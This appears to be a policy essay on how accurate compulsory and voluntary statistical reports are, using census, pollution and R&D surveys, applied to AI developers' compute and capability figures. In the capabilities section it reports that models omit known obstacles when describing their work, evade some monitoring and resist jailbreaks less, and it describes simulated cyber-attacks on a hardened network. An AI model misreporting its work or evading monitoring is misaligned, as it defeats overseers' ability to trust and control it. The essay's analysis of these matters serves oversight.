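Statistics Canada decides which areas' figures to publish using a "global non-response rate", which combines households that did not reply with questions that respondents skipped. It had withheld census figures for areas with a rate above 25%, but raised the limit to 50% for the voluntary survey. It reports that the survey's rate for the whole country was 26.1%. Under the census limit, the agency would have withheld the figures for Canada as a whole and for 11 of its 13 provinces and territories.

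Even under the looser limit, the first release covered only about 75% of municipalities and similar areas, though these held 97% of the population, according to Jan Kestle of the data firm Environics Analytics in *The Quality Of The NHS Release* (2013). In Saskatchewan, fewer than 60% of such areas had usable figures, according to *National Household Survey provides blurred look at housing*, a critical commentary from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, an advocacy group. Most of the missing places were small, so users of national totals lost little, but a planner in a small prairie town might have had no figures for it.

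Global News analysed the results and found that the survey under-represented both the very rich and the very poor. The American test also had too few rich households, so voluntary surveys may regularly under-represent the rich. But the Canadian evidence is weaker on causes, because the population changed in the five years between the two forms.

Statistics Canada could at least check some of its results. It tested its figures on ethnic origin against sources that included the 2006 census, the 2011 census questions on language and government immigration records, according to an agency note that Maclean's reprinted as *Notes on non-response bias*. A voluntary survey is much easier to correct when compulsory data exist alongside it. Canada made the long form compulsory again for the 2016 census.

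### Experiments on companies

The Census Bureau used to ask manufacturers each year what they spent on controlling pollution. For the 1989 survey, it made answering compulsory for some plants and voluntary for others, and followed both groups up in the same way. Tucker, Kydoniefs and colleagues (1998), in *Establishment Nonresponse*, give the response rates:

| Plants | Compulsory | Voluntary | Difference (points) |
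|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.5% | 61.5% | 21.0 |
| New to the survey | 81.2% | 56.4% | 24.8 |
| Surveyed before | 85.4% | 74.1% | 11.3 |

Plants also replied sooner when response was compulsory, but about one in six still did not answer.

The next year, the bureau tested whether extra effort could make up for the lack of a legal duty to respond. It tried telephone calls before the mailing, calls after it, intensive calls around the deadlines, and certified mail. Certified mail helped most, but every voluntary group still had a lower response rate than a compulsory group that had received no special attention. When the bureau made the survey compulsory again for the voluntary groups in 1991, their response rates rose by 12 to 27 percentage points.

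The effect on the published figures was smaller than the effect on response. Tucker and colleagues report that a wholly voluntary survey would have slightly understated the operating costs of pollution control. It would have understated another spending total by more, but mainly because of how the bureau filled in figures for plants that had not replied.

The bureau left the plants of the largest companies out of the experiment because it assumed they would be less likely to report if they had a choice, and it did not want to lose their data. The assumption may well be right, but the experiment could not test it, which limits its relevance to frontier developers.

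The bureau's survey of industrial research and development put compulsory and voluntary questions on the same form, so their response rates can be compared within one survey. In 1988, 84% of companies gave their total research costs, which was compulsory, but only 62% gave the voluntary split between basic research, applied research and development, according to Bond's *Documentation of Nonsampling Error Issues*. As a result, the bureau did not divide nearly $30 billion of spending among those three categories. The National Science Foundation's *Technical Notes* report that in the 1993 survey, the bureau had to estimate 29.6% of the total number of research scientists and engineers, a voluntary item, but only 4% to 6% of the totals for sales, employment and research spending.

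Not all of that gap is due to compulsion, because a company can take its sales from its accounts but has to work out how much of its research was "basic". But the foundation also reports that some companies refused on principle to answer any voluntary question. This fits a 1989 survey of record-keeping, in which 33% of companies filed only the Census Bureau forms that the law required and 21% filed all the bureau's forms. Mesenbourg and Ambler describe that survey in *Response Improvement Initiatives in the 1992 Economic Censuses*, along with a cheap remedy that followed. The bureau began printing on the envelopes of its Quarterly Financial Report that the law required a response. Within a year, the response rate rose from 82.2% to 88.1% overall, and from 67.5% to 78.1% among smaller companies. There was no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

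### The effect of changing a question

The Census Bureau's estimate of business AI use jumped after the bureau reworded a question, although response remained voluntary. The estimate comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". By that measure, the share rose gradually from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025, according to Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The bureau then changed the question to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", so businesses that used it for marketing, finance or administration could also answer yes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that the rate jumped to 17%.

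Changing a few words in the AI question raised the estimate by 70%, and nonresponse would be unlikely to produce a change of that size. If a fifth of businesses had failed to reply and the survey had found that 10% used AI when the true figure was 17%, then 45% of the businesses that didn't reply would have to use AI. In the pollution experiment, removing the legal duty to respond lowered the response rate by 21 percentage points but barely changed the estimate of operating costs.

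The new rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among businesses with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. The overall rate is low partly because every business counts equally, whatever its size.

Comparing different surveys of AI use does not isolate the effect of compulsion well. The Census Bureau also runs an Annual Business Survey, which is compulsory, according to PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Announces 2025 Mandatory Business Surveys*. Comparing its results with those of the voluntary survey would be informative only if both had asked the same question about the same period. Private measures differ in still more ways. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, publishes its own index of AI adoption and argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*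 that the old official rate was too low. The new wording supports that view. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, so a gap between its index and the official rate could reflect who is covered as easily as who chose to answer.

Improving a survey question's wording makes new answers harder to compare with old ones. Ramp spoke to a Census Bureau economist who had opposed the change in wording because it broke the series that began in 2023. The Federal Reserve (2026) marks the break in a note under its chart, but a reader who missed the note could mistake the jump in the figures for a real boom.

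A break like this would be harder to notice in a survey of training compute. If a new definition raised every developer's answer by 70%, the change would look like about four months of ordinary growth in the largest training runs. An agency that changed its definition could ask for answers under both the old and new definitions for a year, which would be a nuisance for thousands of businesses but quite easy for ten developers.

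### How much carries over to frontier developers

The 20-point fall in response that both the American household test and the pollution experiment found is a poor forecast for frontier developers. Those surveys relied on mail to reach large numbers of people, and compulsion saved the expense of following up with them, whereas developers are few and easy to find. For its 1992 economic census, the Census Bureau assigned each of 68 analysts 10 or 15 of the largest companies, and the analysts telephoned them before the forms arrived and again when replies were late. One analyst with that workload could handle every frontier developer in the United States.

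One refusal does much more harm, as in the earlier example of ten developers in which the largest did not reply. Similarly, in the 1993 research survey, about 80% of communication equipment makers replied, including 89% of those known to have substantial research budgets, yet the bureau had to estimate a third of the industry's research spending. The question was compulsory, so a legal duty to answer does not rule out this problem. Reweighting the replies would not fix it either, because no other developer is similar enough to OpenAI to stand in for it.

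It is hard to predict whether the largest developers would refuse a voluntary survey. Tucker and colleagues cite a study of North Carolina businesses in which large establishments, and those in highly profitable industries, were less likely to respond. But they also report that larger mines and factories were slightly more likely than smaller ones to join the government's survey of producer prices (85.2% versus 83.1%). Most of the companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index approached declined to report on themselves, but they were being asked to publish their answers, so a confidential government survey should get a better response. Even then, company legal departments would have no reason to approve an optional form. A legal duty to answer would give them one, though it would not ensure that the answers were accurate.

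In the research survey, companies mostly gave their totals and often left out the voluntary breakdown. This suggests that an agency that can make only a few questions compulsory should choose the ones whose answers it needs most. If it required AI developers to give their total number of chips, but made the split between training, research and serving users optional, it would probably get good answers about the total, even though it needs the split more.

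The pollution experiment is also relevant to laws that expire, such as the Defense Production Act. When response was voluntary, 74% of plants that had been in the survey before responded, compared with 56% of newcomers. The returning plants may have been more cooperative businesses, but a form is also easier to fill in when somebody has done it before and the records are in place. If experience explains the difference, a lapse in the law would reduce response less after several years of compulsory reports than in the first year, when developers were still deciding what to record.

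## Company reports checked against a second source

Companies are more likely to answer a survey when the law requires it, but their answers may still be wrong. Checking them requires a second record of the same quantity, which most surveys lack. US research spending is an exception, because many companies report it to both statisticians and investors. Air pollution is another, because government monitors measure some of the same chemicals that plants report releasing.

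### Two figures for one research budget

Total research spending was one of the few compulsory items on the Census Bureau's research survey. Listed companies also report research spending in the 10-K, the annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the 1990s, the economists Hall and Long compared the two sets of figures.

Hall and Long's comparison is the closest parallel to an AI developer that gives one compute figure to a statistical agency and another to the public. But the law requires listed companies to report in their 10-Ks any research spending that their accountants consider material, so both of the figures Hall and Long compared were compulsory, though only one was public. Their results can't show how accurate a voluntary figure, such as one in a company's blog post, would be. Companies without listed shares file no 10-K. According to the National Science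 Foundation (1994), which sponsored the survey and funded the comparison, 2,600 to 2,800 companies in the survey did not report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005), Hall and Long found that in the answers for 1991 and 1992, the two figures often differed because they covered different 12-month periods, treated research done abroad differently, or defined research differently. The survey's confidentiality rules kept Hall and Long from publishing detailed tables by industry and cause, so the best evidence on the size of the differences comes from an earlier check.

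Bond describes that check, which the National Science Foundation published in 1985. It covered the 200 companies that spent the most on research, and it adjusted as far as possible for known differences in what the two figures include. Of the 200, 36 had no 10-K. The rest compared as follows:

| Difference between survey and 10-K | Companies | Share of the 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3% | 62 | 38% |
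| 3–10% | 32 | 20% |
| 10–25% | 44 | 27% |
| More than 25% | 26 | 16% |

So 43% of these large companies gave two figures that were more than 10% apart, for a quantity that their own accountants track.

The totals were much closer, differing by 3% in 1976 and 1981 and by 8% in 1983, because many of the companies' differences cancelled out. But if the differences had been random, a typical difference of 15% across 164 companies of equal size would have left a gap of only about 1% in the total. A few very large companies would make the gap bigger, but a gap of 8% suggests that many companies differed in the same direction. The 10-K total was apparently lower each time.

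The lower 10-K total is some evidence against a common worry about company reports. Some participants at a 1997 National Research Council workshop suspected that 10-K figures were less reliable than survey answers, because a company can raise its share price by seeming to invest more in research (*Industrial Research and Innovation Indicators*, 1997). If that were the main problem, the 10-K total should have been higher. The foundation's explanation was that 10-Ks included engineering and routine technical services, but Bond points out that this would also have made the 10-K total higher. A later check suggests that the gap arose because some companies left employee benefits and overheads out of their 10-K figures but included them in the survey.

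The gap changed over time. Hall and Long found that research spending in the 10-Ks showed no slowdown in the 1980s, while the survey showed a decline. An official would have worried about American research after reading the survey but not after reading the 10-Ks. The survey total rose relative to the 10-K total in the early 1980s and apparently fell relative to it later, so no fixed correction could have reconciled the two series.

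### Where the differences came from

The mismatch in reporting periods has little effect on figures for research spending but could have a large effect on figures for compute. If a company's research budget grows by 10% a year, moving the 12-month period by three months changes the total by about 2%. If a developer's annual compute grew 4.6-fold a year, as the compute used in the largest training runs has, the same shift would change its total by 46%. A survey of AI developers would have to specify exact dates, and anyone comparing its results with published figures would need to know the dates those figures cover.

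Differences in definition are harder to remove. The survey's instructions exclude routine product testing and technical services. The accounting standard for 10-Ks excludes changes to a product for one particular customer, even if research staff make them. A company can follow both rules and still have trouble deciding where an engineer's time belongs. The US tax credit for research uses a third definition.

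Who fills in the form also matters. The National Research Council cites a Census Bureau study which found that research staff understood the survey's categories well. But the person who answered usually worked in the finance or government relations office and was less likely to understand them. Until the 2003 survey, the definitions were in separate instructions, not on the form. The 10-K often came from a different department from the one that answered the survey. For training compute, the equivalent would be a lawyer reporting only pre-training while the engineers' technical report also counts reinforcement learning.

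One suggestion at the 1997 workshop was to print each company's 10-K figure on its survey form and ask the company to make its answers consistent with that figure. This would have saved analysts a lot of trouble, but companies could have copied the figure, so comparing the two sources would no longer have been a test.

Independent answers can match and still be wrong. The council mentions a large retailer, well known for how it manages distribution, that listed no research programme in its 10-K. A company that doesn't think of such work as research would probably report none in the survey either, so both sources would show zero.

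The differences have persisted through all these inquiries. *Do Multi-R&D Establishment Firms Explain Some of the Differences in R&D Expenditures* (Baxamusa, 2025) examines whether companies with several research sites account for part of the gap.

### When the definitions match

The Census Bureau, Bureau of Economic Analysis and National Science Foundation's *Research and Development Data Link Project* (2005) came close to testing whether two surveys with the same definition get the same answers, as they should if definitions are the only problem. The Bureau of Economic Analysis surveys multinational companies, using essentially the same definition of research spending as the Census Bureau. The 2002 law that protects statistical replies also lets the two agencies share business data, and this project was the first to do so under it.

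The figures were mostly comparable. But in 1999, 11 American parent companies each had research totals that differed by more than $500 million between the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Census Bureau. Those differences add up to more than $5.5 billion, or over 4% of the $126.3 billion that all American parent companies reported to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The main causes were incorrect reports to one of the agencies and the Census Bureau's estimates for missing answers.

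Company boundaries caused most of the large differences in the other half of the project, which covered American companies with foreign owners in 1997. For eight of these companies, the two agencies' totals differed by more than $200 million. In five of those cases, one agency had a figure for the whole company and the other had a figure for a single subsidiary. Others had bought or sold a major business that year, and the agencies had reports from different sides of the sale. A few companies had wrongly included research done abroad.

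The same problem affects simpler quantities. Long and Ravenscraft, whose work Bond describes, compared 7,136 sales figures from the research survey with figures from the Census Bureau's quarterly financial reports. Three-quarters were within 10% of each other. Sales are about the easiest number for a company to look up, yet some companies gave sales only for the divisions that did research, and some may have included foreign sales. (Some of the mismatches may have been the researchers' fault, since they had to retype old questionnaires to rebuild part of their file.)

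AI developers have complicated boundaries too. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are parts of larger companies, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Each could answer a survey accurately without making clear whether the answer covered the laboratory or the parent company.

### Companies missing from the survey

The largest error that a second source has exposed in research statistics came from companies that the survey had missed. In Britain, companies can claim tax relief on their research, and their claims added up to far more than the official survey found. The Office for National Statistics (2022) had not expected the two to match exactly, but concluded that they should have been closer. When it compared them company by company, it found that large companies had reported similar figures to both. The difference was among small and medium-sized businesses. Far more of these did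 research than the survey indicated, as Darren Morgan of the statistics office told a UK parliamentary committee.

The CBI, an employers' group, says in its article *Business R&D investment is over £15bn a year higher than we thought* that the correction raised the estimate of business research by more than half, or about £15 billion a year. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Spotlight on Quality* (2024) traces the problem to 2015, when the government made the relief more generous for smaller companies. More of them started doing research, and the survey's sampling methods could not capture them. In November 2022 the statistics office asked the regulator to suspend the official quality mark for its regional and industry estimates.

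The tax claims were not fully reliable either. Around the same time, Chancellor Jeremy Hunt cut the relief for small businesses, citing evidence that some had fraudulently overstated their spending (Science|Business' *Controversy intensifies over UK R&D tax relief*). The gap between the two sources had first drawn public attention to the possible overstatement. Business groups replied that the revised statistics showed the spending was real. Both sides may have been partly right, because a gap between two sources does not show which one is wrong.

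The American project also led the Census Bureau to add more than 500 foreign-owned companies and more than 60 American parent companies that were missing from its samples. These accounted for only 2.8% and 0.8% of the research spending in their respective files. Omitting one frontier developer would distort a survey of training compute far more.

A payer's records can also test a company's answers. The US government records what it spends on research at companies and universities, and they report what they received. In 2007, federal agencies reported $127 billion and the recipients $107 billion, according to the National Science Board's *Tracking R&D Expenditures*. Much of the gap was in business research. In the late 1980s, recipients had reported more than the agencies did. The National Research Council found that swings in the gap closely matched changes in how the National Science Foundation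 collected the data, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the surveys. A developer's compute report could be checked against a cloud provider's invoices in the same way, and the two could easily differ by 16%, as the 2007 figures did, even if both companies reported honestly.

### Pollution reports and air monitors

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the chemicals that American plants release. Plants that use enough of a listed chemical must report each year how many pounds of it went into the air, water or land. The law doesn't require them to install meters, so many figures are estimates. A plant might multiply the tonnes of metal it processed by a standard amount of lead released per tonne. Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023) note in *Validity and Self-Reported Data* that the plant's own employees measure and report its releases, and that researchers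 have made few attempts to check self-reported data of this kind.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared changes in the air emissions that plants reported with changes in the concentrations that the Environmental Protection Agency's monitors measured. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount.

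This is evidence that some of the reported progress was not real, but the two sources measure different things. Plants report the pounds they release over a year, while monitors measure a chemical's concentration in the air at one spot, which also depends on the wind, traffic and businesses too small to report. Suppose that reporting plants account for 40% of a chemical at a monitor and say they have halved their emissions. If they are right and nothing else changes, the concentration should fall by 20%. If it falls by only 5%, the plants may have cut their emissions by just an eighth, or they may have reported correctly while emissions from everything else rose by a quarter. The monitor's readings alone aren't enough to tell which happened, or which plant, if any, was wrong.

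### The first-digit test

De Marchi and Hamilton's other test needs no measurement of the plants at all. In many large collections of honest numbers, the first digit is much more often a 1 than a 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with each digit *d*:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This comes to 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2, 7.9% for 5 and 4.6% for 9. The reason is easiest to see in steady growth. A quantity growing at 10% a year takes about seven years to go from 100 to 200, with a first digit of 1 the whole time, but only about one year to go from 900 to 1,000, with a first digit of 9. The law tends to hold for numbers that range over several powers of ten, as emissions from small workshops and giant smelters do.

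People who invent or guess numbers usually don't reproduce the pattern of first digits that Benford's law predicts. In 1,000 honestly reported figures, about 79 should begin with a 5. If 113 did, and the other first digits kept their usual proportions, a standard statistical test would reject the law at the 5% level.

Some honest data do not follow Benford's law, so De Marchi and Hamilton first checked whether the first digits of the concentrations measured by monitors became steadily rarer from 1 to 9. Where they did, De Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports to show a similar pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

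Heavy regulation gives plants a motive to report low numbers, but the digits can't show whether anyone did so deliberately. A manager who writes "about 500 pounds" every year out of laziness disturbs the digit pattern as much as one who is hiding something. The pattern may also differ for innocent reasons, such as many similar plants using the same estimating formula.

The test also can't detect a uniform understatement, which is the error that matters most for a total. If every plant reported exactly half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by the same amount leaves the pattern unchanged. In later digit tests, the inventory as a whole fit the law reasonably well. This suggests that invented figures are not widespread, but it doesn't rule out a standard formula that gives every plant too low a figure.

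The first-digit test is close to useless for frontier developers because there are so few of them. Among ten honestly reported compute figures, about three should begin with 1, but chance could produce none or six. Even with thousands of developers, the test would miss a mistake about utilisation that they all shared. It might work on the thousands of individual jobs in one developer's scheduling log, if somebody first established what a genuine log looks like.

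### Whether the reports improved

Self-reported figures can become more accurate over time. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, took advantage of a regulatory change and used digit tests to follow plants' reports of the lead they emitted and the lead they sent elsewhere. They found that the emissions reports had become more accurate, which they call a puzzle in their title. The comparison with lead sent elsewhere is useful because a shipment, unlike smoke, has a recipient who may keep a record of it. But a better fit to Benford's law is only indirect evidence of accuracy, for the reasons above.

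These pollution studies all examine compulsory reports, so they show that such reports can be inaccurate, but not whether voluntary ones would be better or worse. Testing that would require plants that reported the same pollutant under both systems, with the same measurements to check them against. Even then, the plants that volunteered might be those with the best records or the most flattering figures, so a simple comparison of accuracy would not separate the effect of the law from the effect of which plants volunteered.

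### Which case training compute resembles

Differences in record-keeping probably explain much of the contrast between the research spending and pollution figures. A company's research spending goes through its payroll and accounts, which auditors check because investors rely on them. Hall and Long concluded that accountants had put substantial effort into following the definitions. Emissions often have no such record, and a plant that estimates them may never find out that it was wrong. Compulsory figures should therefore be accurate when definitions are clear and someone audits the underlying records for another purpose, but they may become less accurate when companies estimate and nobody measures. Two cases can't prove this, particularly since the inventory also publicly names each plant, which gives plants a reason to look clean that companies in a confidential survey don't have.

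Parts of a compute figure, like research spending, leave records. Chip-hours appear in scheduling logs, invoices and accounts. For pre-training, calculating compute from the number of parameters and tokens avoids the need to guess utilisation. There are also few enough frontier developers that an agency could discuss every definition with each of them, which the Census Bureau could not do with more than 20,000 companies.

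To convert chip-hours to operations, a developer multiplies the hours it has logged by an assumed utilisation, much as a plant estimates its pollution by multiplying its output by a standard emission rate. Financial auditors check what the chips cost but have no reason to check how many operations they performed, and there is no equivalent of an air monitor outside the plant to provide an independent measurement. Unsettled counting rules and the incentive to stay below a threshold make the conversion even less reliable.

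On balance, total training compute is currently closer to the pollution case, although chip-hours alone are closer to research spending. Even research spending figures are not very accurate for individual companies. About one in six of the largest research companies gave two figures more than 25% apart, which is close to the 30% margin the European Commission allows for compute. Errors of that size would hardly affect a long-run trend, but they could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

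Drift could distort the trend more, even if the developer is honest. Suppose a developer measures its utilisation once, finds that it is 40%, and uses that number in every later report. As it shifts more of its work to reinforcement learning, its real utilisation falls to 25%. Its reported compute is accurate in the first year but 60% too high a few years later, even though it reports its chip-hours correctly throughout. Because its answers would look consistent from year to year, an agency would have to ask when the developer last measured its utilisation, and on which jobs.

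## Capabilities: developers' answers and direct government tests

A developer can look up how many chip-hours it used, but finding out what its model can do requires testing it, and the score depends on how the test is set up. A government that wants capability figures can ask developers for their test results, read their published system cards, or test the models itself. In each case, it needs to know the test conditions to interpret the scores.

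### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two setups. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's software. In November 2026 the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

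Engineers call the software around a model a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The scores depend on how much reasoning the tester allows, too:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
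|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort moves the standard score by 45 points and the adapted score by only three. More effort does not always help, since the model did twice as well with none as with a little. It does not always cost more either. With the standard harness, the run at maximum effort produced the best result for $26,098, while the run at medium effort cost $48,090 and produced a mediocre one.

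An official comparing companies should use the score from the standard harness, which is fairer for that purpose. But OpenAI's customers can use the features in the adapted harness, so its score of 99.9% is the better guide to what somebody could get the model to do, which is usually what a safety agency wants to know.

The choice of harness can also change which company is ahead. ARC Prize gave OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 7.8%, far behind the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% when it ran the test itself with two extra settings. That score, almost five times ARC Prize's, put OpenAI in first place.

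OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted its method. He objected only to harnesses built for a particular benchmark. He said general settings available to every customer were fair if the tester clearly reported them and the cost. The independent tester had not used the settings that let the model do its best, so its score was not more reliable simply because it was independent.

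Both GPT-6 Astra scores came from ARC Prize, which published them on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9% score. A company can therefore give a flattering picture even with accurate, independently measured figures, by choosing which ones to report.

### What a score depends on

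In the audit of forecasting evidence described earlier, Costa sets out what goes into a benchmark result. In simplified form:

score = f(ability; test version, prompting and tools, computing budget, grader) + error

Only the first term is a property of the model. The tester chooses everything else, so an official who compares two scores has to know that those choices were the same. One of those choices is the grader. Many tests now use another AI model to grade the answers, and Costa cites a study in which the same answers received different scores when the researchers replaced one AI grader with another.

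A model's score can depend heavily on the version of the test. OpenAI's announcement gave GPT-6 Astra 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack flaws in software. The company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, from noze, reports a score of 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder to attack. A developer could enter either score on a form with one box marked "ExploitBench score".

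Even a careful revision of a test can distort a trend. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Costa compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the measure on the seven systems with results for both. If version 1.1 had lengthened every horizon by the same percentage, a line fitted to the logarithms of the two sets of results would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

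A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times (2^1.206) on the new one. If one model's horizon was 64 times another's on the old version, it would be about 150 times as long on the new one. If horizons doubled every seven months on the old version, they would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. An analyst who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake the change in tasks for faster progress.

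Seven systems is a small sample, and the interval only just excludes 1. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with results on both versions. An agency could collect those results by running the old and new tests side by side on a wide range of models, much as survey researchers can ask a question in both its old and new wording for a year. It would have to test the older models before developers withdrew them, because closed models can't be tested once nobody has access to them.

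### Asking developers for their results

In its 2024 survey and proposed rule, the Commerce Department asked developers for the results of their red-team tests. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) shows how hard such a question is to write. The proposed rule referred to "relevant" testing without naming the subjects, so METR suggested listing biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

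METR also noticed that the draft asked companies what they had done to improve performance on these tests. On a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, a higher score means a more dangerous model, so a company could have taken the question to mean the opposite of what the bureau intended. METR proposed replacing "performance" with "safety".

For the questionnaire, METR suggested asking for scores on named benchmarks, such as a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. For some items it also suggested asking for the method, including the time allowed and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model that solves a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Two honest companies could therefore report 20% and 89% for equally capable models. For the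 multiple-choice test, METR asked only for the accuracy, though prompting can change that score too.

A list of benchmarks also goes out of date. METR expected new tests to replace the ones it suggested. Once a model scores 100% on a test, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can no longer distinguish it from a better model. A government that changed the list every year would keep the tests useful but could not compare results across years, unless it paid for the overlap that Costa recommends.

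A bigger weakness is that METR's wording covered only tests "that the company has conducted". A developer that had never tested its model for a dangerous skill would have left the answer blank, which would have looked much like the answer of a developer whose model lacked that skill. The bureau could have required companies to run particular tests, but that would have gone well beyond asking what they already knew.

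### Reading system cards

System cards give officials much of this information without a survey. They also include unfavorable findings that a sales document would leave out. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's card as reporting that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading some kinds of monitoring. OpenAI also reported that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) during development, and that it had adjusted them in response.

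Developers have more mixed incentives when they report capability than when they report compute. A high score in mathematics helps sell a model, while a high score for assistance with weapons brings extra safeguards and unwelcome attention. So it would be wrong to expect the figures in a card to be all too high or all too low.

A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this threshold. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less alarming. The model succeeded in all the simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the capabilities Irregular saw "did not extend to successful attacks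 against fully hardened targets".

The two assessments don't strictly conflict, because one evaluator can fail to observe a capability that another can't rule out. The developer's assessment was the less reassuring of the two. The disagreement is hard to resolve from the published text because "hardened" is vague without a description of the network.

The developer writing a card decides which tests to run, where to set the thresholds and whether the model has crossed them. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that companies still did much of the safety testing in-house, even though some had called for independent assessment.

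### British government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests models itself. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and it published the main trends that December. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The report is to appear regularly, which makes it the closest thing to official statistics on capability. The UK government (2025) describes the results as coming from "controlled tests, not real-world use".

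In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. The later estimate applies to models limited to 2.5 million tokens, a condition people can easily omit when quoting the trend.

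AISI published its hardest test so far on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details, and had to recover the hashed (scrambled) password of the company's research systems administrator.

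Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of successful runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
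| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The model succeeded twelve times in a row, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would have a one in twenty chance of doing the same. The test conditions matter more than this sampling error. A fault in the network's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. OpenAI's safeguards were off, some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and no security team was watching.

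Other conditions may have held the models back. Help Net Security reports that AISI thought better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which AISI described as a minimum. That description is fair for the network as tested, including its faulty router, but it doesn't follow that the models would do at least as well against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

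The result may have depended on the computing budget. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit AISI used for its earlier trend. If AISI had applied that limit here and counted tokens in the same way, it would have stopped the median run after about 3% of its length and recorded a failure.

AISI published so much about the test conditions that outsiders can debate what the result means, which they can't do with the Commerce Department's survey. They still can't use the result to rank companies, because all three models came from OpenAI and AISI had not yet tested other developers' models on the same network.

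### American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the nearest American equivalent to AISI. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Costa singles out the evaluation's design because it addresses several of the problems above at once. CAISI fixed the software around the models and the number of tokens they could use, included some unpublished tasks, and reported the cost of the work along with the results.

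CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school and university exams that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest version:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

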